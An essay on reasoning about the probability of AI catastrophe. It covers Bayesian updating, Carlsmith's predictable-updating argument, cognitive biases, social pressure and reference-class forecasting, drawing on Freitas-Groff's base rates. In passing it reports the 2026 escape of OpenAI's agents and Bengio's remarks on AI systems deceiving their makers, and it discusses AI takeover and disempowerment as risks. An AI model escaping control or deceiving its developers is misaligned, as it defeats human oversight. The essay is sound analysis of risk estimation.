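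Larger rises can be reasonable too, especially when the estimate has a deadline. Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time and is 90% sure it will arrive this century. If the news raises their chance of its arriving by 2036 from 30% to 80%, their estimate of catastrophe by 2036 should rise from 6% to 16%. Their estimate for the century should rise only from 18% to 20%, even if they are now certain that superhuman AI will arrive. If that estimate also nearly triples, they must have changed their mind about how dangerous AI is, which news about speed alone doesn't justify.

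News about speed can justify a larger rise in p(doom) for people who think speed itself is dangerous. In the earlier invented example, where the risk was 40% with foom and 4% without it, raising the chance of foom from 25% to 50% took p(doom) from 13% to 22%. METR's finding would justify that rise if it is three times as likely in a world headed for foom as in one that isn't. To justify 35%, it would have to be about 19 times as likely, which is a lot to expect from one report about one company. However fast AI improves, p(doom) can't exceed 40% in this example unless the person also comes to think that foom is more dangerous.

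Carlsmith's steps can be used in the same way. Powerful AI systems that plan and act now look much more feasible than in 2021, and companies are competing to build them. But even certainty about his first two steps would raise his estimate from 5.1% to only 9.9%. Any further rise has to come from the later steps or from routes outside his list. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 is some evidence that such systems are hard to control. OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models afterwards, which is some evidence that people respond to warnings. Carlsmith gave such responses as a reason to doubt his fourth step.

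How much an event should raise someone's estimate also depends on how much it surprised them. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 10% chance of doom and was already 90% sure that AI would be speeding up AI research by the end of 2026. Even if doom were impossible without that speed-up, seeing it happen could justify raising their estimate only to 10/90, or 11%. If they go to 20% because the prospect suddenly feels real, the increase is more than the event can justify. Superforecasters could justify a much larger increase, since in 2022 they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. By the same calculation, that result alone could have justified raising a 0.38% chance of extinction to as much as 17%, though only if AI could never have caused extinction without first winning the medal.

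## Could people be underestimating the risk instead?

If people overestimate dangers that come to mind easily, we should expect them to underestimate dangers that don't. Human extinction may be one of these, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can push people towards action or inaction. People who work on AI may also have reasons to prefer a low estimate, such as their career or reputation. Estimates of P(doom) could therefore be too low even after years of discussion about AI catastrophe.

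### The largest flood anyone remembers

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argued that people tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, based mainly on evidence about floods. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when large subsidies make it a bargain. Research from 1962 suggested that they struggle to imagine floods that have never happened, so they prepare for losses no larger than those from the worst recent flood. Dams make this worse because they stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare flood that gets through then does so much damage that average yearly damage rises.

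Small AI accidents might set a similar limit. If an AI agent hacks a company and engineers repair the damage, people may come to assume that AI accidents don't get much worse than that. Superforecasters' answers fit this pattern, since they expect AI to cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people but doubt that one would escalate to kill a large part of humanity. This doesn't show that they underestimate the risk, because they would give the same answers if they were right.

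Yudkowsky also warned that detailed reassurance can be as misleading as a detailed disaster story. Suppose someone says AI is safe because of five safeguards, all of which have to work. If each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%.

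The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener describes a related problem, the "tragedy of the uncommons", in a lecture summarised on CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent this, but they can't learn that way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener adds that people become numb to very large numbers of victims. This could make them care too little about extinction without making them think it less likely.

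Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such dangers. The surveys support this only in part. College graduates in the forecasting tournament's public survey gave AI extinction nearly as high a probability as the AI experts did when the graduates answered in percentages. They gave a far lower one when they answered in the "1 in X" format. People in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues overestimated rare causes of death even without publicity.

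These results are compatible if people neglect unprecedented dangers until someone asks about them. A person who never thinks about AI extinction acts as if its probability were zero, but may still say 2% when asked in a survey. If so, Yudkowsky and Wiener are mostly right about what people prepare for, but their argument gives little reason to raise the estimate of someone who already thinks about AI risk every day.

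### What survivors can learn

Human extinction would leave nobody to remember it. Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that this makes the historical record misleading. All observers will find that their own species has survived so far, even in a very dangerous universe, so a long history without a fatal disaster may not be reassuring.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the historical record is a reliable guide to how common fatal disasters are. Humanity has lasted a long time, which would be unlikely if such disasters were common. Similarly, 1,000 tails in a row would be good evidence that a coin rarely lands heads. Thomas compares the record with the catch from a net that has six-inch holes, which is no evidence of how many smaller fish are in the pond. History might look similar, since nobody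 can find a fatal disaster in their own past, but people also know how long humanity has survived.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about one in a million. They also checked whether survivorship bias could undermine the argument that our long survival implies a low natural risk. If extinction were that common, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would mostly have developed it unusually quickly, so their histories would be shorter than ours. The bias becomes severe only if a species capable of science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to evolve, which they consider implausible.

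The lack of any memory of extinction is therefore no reason to think natural extinction is more likely than it looks. But the bound covers only dangers our ancestors faced, which didn't include AI. It would be a mistake to dismiss AI catastrophe because humanity has always survived, or to raise p(doom) because the record doesn't cover AI.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes a different reason to think estimates are too low. When a new model comes out, people can become much more worried even if it is about as capable as they expected, because the danger now feels real. He argues that if they can predict this reaction, they should usually raise their estimates now.

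The argument depends on a rule of probability. Today's estimate should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of the estimates you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to have each one. In Carlsmith's example, someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put p(doom) at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be:

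0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

From a distance, though, the same person may not feel the danger. They might guess that a scarily smart model would raise their estimate only to 20%, which puts their estimate today at 18%. Then the model arrives, as they expected, and their estimate jumps to 50%.

This inconsistency could cost them money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom happens, and its holder could still collect. They agree in advance to sell the ticket for $30 if the model turns out scary smart, because they expect it to be worth $20 to them by then. If the model does turn out that way, they think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

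The rule does allow people to predict the direction of a change. Suppose you're in a boat on a river, and there's an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. There's an 80% chance that you'll see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you'll see it and your estimate will drop to zero. The average is still 8%. If your estimate jumps to 50% when the sign doesn't appear, you must have changed your mind about how dangerous waterfalls are. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but not certain, and probably safe, can reasonably expect to become a little more worried as it gets closer.

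There is also a limit to how much anyone should expect their estimate to rise. If your estimate is 1% but you think there's a 30% chance that it will be 10% next year, that possibility alone contributes 3 percentage points to the average of your possible future estimates, so your estimate should already be at least 3%. In general, the chance that your estimate will grow to x times its present size should be at most 1/x.

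Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once gave an estimate of one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever reach 0.2%. The limit also applies to someone who is 99.99% sure of doom, who should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. His 2021 report gave a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe. That implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems became possible and affordable. He realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he faced machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate, and recommends "just saying 'oops'" over defending an old number to stay consistent.

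### Is the later fear any better?

The rule shows that the estimates before and after a predictable rise are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That person should ignore the fear when it comes rather than raise their estimate before boarding.

He thinks AI is different because his future self will have seen more of what happens. He also thinks first-hand experience makes an abstract danger feel real. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, he writes, but he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means. This comparison partly weakens his argument, because p(doom) is more like the casualty count, and seeing a danger up close can show how bad it would be without showing how likely it is.

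Sometimes a strong reaction reveals a gap in someone's reasoning. Carlsmith had used Siri and could easily have worked out what a smarter version would be like, but he had never really pictured talking to an intelligent machine, and part of him was surprised when he first had such a conversation. In a case like this, the earlier estimate may have left something out. People can check by asking what they would now add to their original reasoning. A mechanism they had missed is a reason to raise the estimate. If they can say only that the risk feels real now, they may be reacting like the passenger on the plane.

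Feelings about AI can also fade. Carlsmith notes that people get used to new AI quickly because the rest of their lives, such as their flat and their back pain, stays the same. He would still trust his future self if it were less afraid. He objects to counting only changes in one direction, and recalls a worried person who said they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

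### Rises that come from mood or company

The same rule can be used against inflated estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% and is about to spend a year at an AI safety organisation. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she will end the year at 20%, as many people there do, and a 40% chance that she will still be at 5%. Her expected estimate at the end of the year is 14%. If she trusts whatever would change her mind, she should be at 14% already.

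But she may suspect that most of the rise would come from wanting to agree with her colleagues. Suppose she thinks the arguments she might hear there would justify going only to 8%. She should then start at 6.8% (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 5%), and if she finds herself at 20% a year later, she should go back down to 8% unless she has learned something she didn't expect. Starting at 5% and ending at 20% makes sense only if what she learns surprises her, and surprise can't be the usual explanation if most newcomers' estimates rise that way.

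The same reasoning applies to the Harvard audience, whose mean estimate rose by about six percentage points. People who go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* know which side the speaker will take and should expect some good arguments for it. A talk that is as persuasive as they expected should leave their estimate about where it was, and a weaker one should lower it. One audience might have heard a surprisingly good talk, but if estimates rise at event after event, they are either too low before the talks or too high afterwards.

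Estimates that shift with mood break the rule more obviously. Suppose someone usually puts the risk at 5%, puts it at 30% after reading a frightening scenario, and knows they will be back at 5% within a week. Since they expect to return to 5%, their estimate should already be 5%.

Carlsmith reports such swings. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom sounds oddly specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations stand out on different days. If so, neither day's estimate is right, because each leaves out part of the case. Writing down the considerations from both kinds of days and judging them together should give a better estimate than waiting for either mood to pass.

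### A career built on AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who founded modern AI, describes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how he failed to take the danger seriously. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Over the following months, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years.

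Bengio thinks people resist the idea that their life's work could be destructive because they want to see themselves as good. His account is evidence that this can happen, though he wrote it after changing his mind, when he had a reason to see his old view as biased. He also says he often thinks about his young grandchild, and feelings like that could raise an estimate of the risk. He warns people on both sides, including himself, about these biases.

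People at AI companies also face financial pressure, since an engineer with valuable shares has an obvious reason not to conclude that the company should stop. But in Field's survey, people in industry were only slightly more dismissive of catastrophic risks than academics were, and a gap that small could have many causes. Some of the best-known high estimates also come from inside the companies, including Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25%, so a financial stake doesn't always keep estimates low. A better test would be to ask the same people for estimates before they join a company and again a few years later, preferably anonymously.

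### The room full of smoke

People may also give low estimates because they don't want to look foolish. *What's a fire alarm for?* (2018) quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley. Students were filling out a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone, all three would have kept quiet less than 2% of the time.

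Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that no event will do the same for advanced AI. According to a summary of Katja Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she thinks he overstates the importance of a single signal, since in practice evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. But she agrees that people tend to be less cautious about risks when others are watching, and suspects that embarrassment is only part of the reason.

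The smoke experiment measured whether students acted, so it can't show how likely they thought a fire was. Someone could privately put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% but say 2% in a meeting. Their stated estimate would be too low even if their belief wasn't.

This pressure has probably weakened, at least among AI researchers. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a conference where Bengio talked openly about AI systems deceiving their makers and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" In some circles, people may even feel pressure to be worried, as Sempere suspected of newcomers to the Bay Area. Comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names would show which pressure is stronger in a given group.

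### Using AI every day

Polls don't show Americans finding AI less frightening as they get used to it. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, but few Americans expect AI to be good for society, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports rising concern among young adults, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that they are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. In Britain, half of people use AI every week despite their concerns, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

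Gallup found a similar pattern between countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Those countries differ from others in many ways besides AI use, so the comparison can't show that using AI makes people worry.

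These polls are evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people comfortable with AI in general. They are much weaker evidence about p(doom), because people may be worrying about jobs or privacy. Someone could become more afraid of losing their job to AI while finding it harder to believe that the program helping with their emails could kill them.

Rapid progress can also become hard to notice. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares major advances that arrive every month to race cars, which are a blur to someone beside the track whether they go 150 miles per hour or 400. People may therefore assume that AI is improving at the same steady rate as before.

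Years of harmless use are some evidence that AI is safe, but perhaps not much. Suppose today's systems would behave well in everyday use in 99% of worlds where AI turns out safe, and in 90% of worlds headed for catastrophe, because the danger comes from more powerful systems. Seeing them behave well should then lower a 10% estimate of catastrophe to about 9.2%. Someone who dropped to 1% because AI had come to feel ordinary would have lowered their estimate far too much, and they could make this mistake without hearing any reassuring arguments.

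### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Both sides like to explain why the other believes what it does. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), for example, traces fears about AI to earlier writing on existential risk and examines how ideologies move people and money into AI safety. Such a history can be accurate and useful, but concluding from it alone that the fears are false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. It would be the same mistake to conclude that an engineer is wrong to think the risk is low just because the engineer owns shares in an AI company.

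The origin of a belief matters when we treat the belief as evidence. We can compare how likely the person would be to hold it if it were true with how likely if it were false. Suppose 90% of people who spend a year in some community would end up worried if AI were dangerous, and 90% would if it were harmless. The likelihood ratio is 1, so their worry gives an outsider no additional reason to worry. If only 45% would end up worried when AI is harmless, the ratio is 2 and their worry is evidence of danger. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief came from a process unconnected to the truth.

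In a second version of Thomas's fishing example, someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so its six-inch holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, a field full of worried people is weak evidence of danger if it admits only those who were already worried, but stronger evidence if they joined because they had studied the risk and found good reasons to worry.

The same test applies to people who aren't worried. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. People who have never heard the arguments for danger would probably be calm whether or not those arguments were good, so their calm is weak evidence of safety. Bengio's earlier confidence was also weak evidence if he would have ignored the risk however large it was. His later change of mind is more informative, at least about how fast AI is advancing, since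 he would hardly have shortened his forecast if ChatGPT had worked badly. An engineer who says AI is safe is more convincing if they have previously recommended cancelling a profitable product on safety grounds.

The same test applies to people who worry about AI. If someone treats a model's misbehaviour as proof of danger, but would have treated good behaviour as proof that the model was hiding something, their conclusion didn't depend on what the model did. A warning from the head of an AI company is strong evidence if it is bad for business, and weaker if it also advertises how powerful the product is.

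A successful debunking argument removes a reason for a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a reader raised their estimate of the risk from 3% to 12% because a group of researchers was worried, then learned that the group would have been worried however large the risk was. The reader should go back to 3%, not to zero. Similarly, a reader who dropped from 3% to 0.5% because a company's engineers seemed relaxed should return to 3% on learning that the engineers would have been relaxed regardless.

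People can check an argument, such as a mathematical proof, without knowing its author's motives. Estimates of p(doom) combine steps that people can check with numbers they have to guess, such as Carlsmith's 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until humanity loses control. Pay, friends and fear can most easily influence the guesses, so it makes most sense to ask how people arrived at those numbers.

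## Can reference classes correct the estimate?

People can't tell how strongly repetition has affected them, and warning them helps only a little, so a useful correction would not rely on introspection. Reference class forecasting is one candidate. The forecaster finds past cases that resemble the new one, works out how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate), and only then considers what is different this time. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a procedure that several governments use. The method is harder to apply to superhuman AI, because there are no known cases of a civilisation building it, whereas Flyvbjerg could learn from hundreds of finished roads and railways.

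### The curriculum that took eight years

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was developing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. The members wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly worse than average. The members carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

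The expert already knew about the other teams but hadn't used that knowledge in the first guess. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a general habit of treating the current problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of past cases. Forecasting from the details of one's own plan is called the inside view, and forecasting from comparable cases is called the outside view.

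A single case is weak evidence, and Kahneman himself wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view's accuracy in this one was "surely a fluke". He expects a well-chosen reference class to show only roughly "where the ballpark is".

Flyvbjerg's version has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
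3. Place the new case in that distribution, moving it up or down only if there is evidence that it differs from the others.

### Roads, railways and a tram

Construction suits the method because the outcomes are known and the errors mostly go one way. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. For the British government, he used such records to calculate how much planners should add to their estimates. A planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget adds 15% to the estimate for a road and 40% for a railway. To cut the risk to 20%, the planner adds 32% for the road and 57% for the railway.

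The first recorded use was in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants applied the surcharge instead and calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The Edinburgh tram project as a whole later overran by 52% in real terms, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018). The comparison with a single line is loose, but the promoters' 25% was clearly too low.

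Most of the wider evidence is favourable too. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually beat conventional cost estimates, for example on 420 public buildings in Turkey. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared the UK, which uses the method, with the US, which didn't. The UK beat its target for finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the US fell short by 17%, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

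The method has also failed in some cases. One study in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues followed a huge Danish public project and found no gain, because the people producing the estimates still had reasons to push them in one direction. Another study, of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as bad ones, and that it beat rival methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A 2017 review found no experimental, statistically validated research on how well the method works outside engineering.

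Flyvbjerg could see from finished projects that planners were too optimistic, but nobody knows from experience whether estimates of p(doom) are too high or too low. The construction record could even support a higher estimate, because making advanced AI safe before someone releases it is also a project with a deadline. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that nine out of ten infrastructure projects go over budget. A company that expects to solve alignment in time may be repeating the curriculum team's mistake.

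Flyvbjerg also separates honest optimism from deliberate distortion. Cities that compete for funds have reasons to understate costs, and they won't adopt a method that exposes this unless someone makes them. Similarly, a base rate can help someone who wants an accurate p(doom), but it won't change the number someone states publicly to alarm people or reassure investors.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

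People who argue about AI mostly draw on three kinds of precedent: failed predictions of doom, earlier technologies, and encounters between more and less capable species or societies.

In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026), who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, compares AI catastrophe scenarios with earlier predictions that failed. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* then supported similar fears with a computer model called World3. Recht thinks AI scenarios have the same structure, in which something grows exponentially and everyone dies if the growth continues. Charts and simulations make such forecasts look more objective than they are.

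This is a fair warning about a style of argument, but two famous failures don't give a base rate. A proper reference class would include every serious warning of disaster that people made at the time, whether or not it came true. Collecting only the failed warnings guarantees a failure rate of 100%. Even a complete class couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

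Recht's own argument also gives a reason to treat AI differently. Recht writes that the scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. The famine Ehrlich predicted had no such backers. If Recht is right about the companies' aims, predictions of superhuman AI belong with announced engineering projects, which are often completed, though often late. That would make the technology more likely than the comparison with Ehrlich suggests, but it wouldn't show that the technology would kill anyone.

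*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), the fullest attempt so far to collect base rates for this question, suggests that earlier technologies are perhaps the most natural reference class for AI. Many inventions looked threatening when they were new, and none of them wiped out humanity. But AI systems increasingly make plans, unlike steam engines and electric motors. If the danger comes from machines that pursue their own goals, the history of those inventions provides little evidence about it.

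The encounters class gives much higher numbers. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans have cleverer brains. Carlsmith found the analogy suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People also cite conquests, such as Spain's defeat of the Aztecs and the Incas. Both peoples lost control of their own future, but their descendants are alive today, so such conquests count as disempowerment rather than extinction.

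### A calculation with invented counts

Suppose we want the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A simple way to turn a record into a probability is

estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past cases and k is the number that ended in disaster. The formula, which mathematicians call Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each kind. Without them, a record of 0 disasters in 20 cases would give a probability of exactly zero, which is too confident. All the counts in this table are invented.

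| Class | Cases (n) | Disasters (k) | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier general-purpose technologies | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Predictions of doom | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Encounters with a more capable species or society | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 18.5%, or 2.8% without the encounters. Including those ten cases from biology and history therefore raises the average almost sevenfold, without adding any facts about AI systems.

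If the other two classes split the remaining weight equally, each extra 10 percentage points of weight on the encounters adds about 4.7 points to the result. A 10% weight gives 7.5%, and an 80% weight gives about 41%. The choice of weight depends on how much someone thinks AI resembles a new species rather than a new tool, which is most of what the two sides were already arguing about.

The low figures are also less reliable than they look, because when a class contains no disasters, the estimate depends entirely on how many cases one lists and on the imaginary cases the formula adds. Splitting the 20 technologies into 200 separate inventions would lower the estimate from 4.5% to 0.5% without any new evidence. Freitas-Groff uses a variant that adds half an imaginary case of each kind instead of a whole one, which would give 2.4% for the same 20 technologies.

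### Real counts have the same problem

Freitas-Groff used real data wherever possible, but the same extinctions give very different figures depending on the reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, that suggests a figure of 50%. But the other seven species of great ape haven't caused any extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, so the average across all eight is about 6%. Across all 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.1%.

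The other classes in the analysis vary just as much. The table shows the estimated chance of extinction over 50 years.

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

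The estimate also depends on the averaging method. Across all its classes, the analysis gives an ordinary average of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%, more than 100 times lower. A geometric mean of the odds gives very small estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the invented example, it would lower the estimate from 18.5% to 7.2%.

If we think exactly one class is right but don't know which, the laws of probability require the ordinary average of the estimates, weighted by how likely each class is to be right. If we think every class gives a rough estimate of the same risk, a geometric mean can be more sensible because it stops one extreme estimate from dominating.

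Freitas-Groff estimates the risk of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That range is far too wide to settle an argument, but it rules out starting from the near-certainty of the most pessimistic forecasters, and few of the reference classes support a risk above 50%. Nor does it support dismissing the whole subject as fantasy. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control were much higher, with averages of 16% to 26%. On this evidence, a person whose p(doom) includes disempowerment should start higher than one who counts only extinction.

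### Is any class good enough?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction has no usable reference class. They grant that no class is ever plainly the correct one and that the problem is "a matter of degree, not kind". A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and using a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a class is harder in politics. Tetlock pointed out that when Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated this as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

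They think AI extinction has less precedent than any of these. We can't infer from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have seen, because the same physics governs both. We have no comparable basis for extrapolating from a chatbot's mistakes to human extinction.

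We can't reliably judge from forecasters' records who picks good reference classes, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore keep rating one-in-a-million risks at 1% without the error ever showing in their record.

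These are strong reasons not to treat a base rate for AI extinction as a measurement, but as a reader commented under the essay, uncertainty means an estimate could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons to suspect inflation, including selection and an "echo chamber" in AI safety. They deliberately leave out reasons to suspect underestimation, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is about how governments should act, and someone who accepts it still needs a way to form their own estimate.

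Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities help people reason about exactly those events that have no clear reference class, and help them say more precisely what they expect. Engineers face a milder form of the problem. Nobody has ever built a fusion power plant, so one team that studied the likely costs recommended comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Engineers will be able to check that comparison against the actual cost once someone builds a plant.

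### What people mean by "the outside view"

Another complaint is that people often claim the authority of reference classes without using one. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things that people had called the outside view in conversation, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and feeling that an idea sounds too weird to be true. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence from construction projects doesn't support the other uses, but they gain credibility from sharing the name.

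A reference class needs a large sample and close similarity, while an analogy can rest on one or two loose matches. By this standard, many arguments about AI that sound statistical are analogies, including Recht's comparison with Ehrlich and Bostrom's with gorillas. Either may be illuminating, but neither provides a base rate until someone counts comparable cases and their outcomes. Using the outside view to dismiss AI doom because it sounds like a religious apocalypse is mostly a reaction to how weird the idea seems.

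Kokotajlo's list also includes the most obvious way to correct for inflation. Someone notices that their community attracts people who think AI is a big deal, so they lower their own estimate, say from 20% to 10%. The reasoning may be sound, but they choose the size of the adjustment by intuition, and they have usually considered only this one bias and not the biases that push estimates down.

Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the term "outside view" and name the method they were using. A critical reviewer thought this went too far, since people also misuse the word "truth" and it remains useful. Another reader kept the distinction between outside and inside views, treating it as the difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Whether or not people keep the term, the practical advice is to ask anyone who appeals to the outside view which cases they counted.

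### Picking the class that suits you

When people argue about AI risk using reference classes, a sceptic usually cites failed prophecies, a worried researcher cites extinct megafauna, and neither changes their estimate. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". People can exploit the method even in construction, where the reference classes are far better. Cantarelli and colleagues cite work suggesting that sponsors may submit a low first estimate because they know a surcharge will be added.

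Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but doesn't think it rules out using reference classes. Some classes are more plausible than others even when none is perfect, and listing them shows which one a person needs to reach their number. Someone whose p(doom) is 40% probably relies heavily on encounters between species, while someone whose p(doom) is 0.01% probably treats AI as one more alleged extinction threat. The two can then argue about whether AI is more like a new species or a new hazard, which is better than arguing about whose friends have sounder judgment.

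Forecasters can make it harder to choose a reference class because of the answer it gives. They can use more than one class and publish the weights, so that others can change them and see how the estimate changes, as Freitas-Groff invites readers to do. They can also gather a large pool of possible cases, then select from it by criteria fixed in advance, as the review by Cantarelli and colleagues describes. Some researchers also give more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one.

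Choosing the reference classes before seeing the result is good practice, but it works less well here than in construction. A planner may not know how far the average bridge goes over budget, but everyone already knows that no technology has killed all humans, so anyone who proposes that class knows it will give a low number. Sceptics and worried researchers could partly correct for this by first agreeing on features, such as whether the newcomer acted on goals of its own, whether the weaker side could have stopped it, and whether the weaker side had designed it. People who don't know the purpose of the exercise could then rate the historical cases on those features, and the ratings would set the weights.

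It also helps to count from records rather than memory, because the availability heuristic biases a list made from memory just as it biases an estimate. A person listing failed prophecies will think of Ehrlich, and one listing extinct animals will think of the dodo and not of the thousands of species that survived.

### Where repetition can still get in

The main advantage of using reference classes to correct inflated estimates is that they give people a starting point that doesn't depend on how familiar or vivid the danger feels. Hearing a claim more often doesn't change the base rate. For example, ten years of conversations about gorillas don't change how many species died out when humans arrived.

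Bias can return in the next step, when the forecaster adjusts the estimate for the case at hand. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that optimism may return to a forecast unless objective evidence supports the adjustment. The Edinburgh tram's planners analysed their risks in detail, but the analysis relied on expert judgment and seems to have made the project look safer than it was. For AI, someone could start from a reasonable base rate and then raise it because of a scenario they have read many times.

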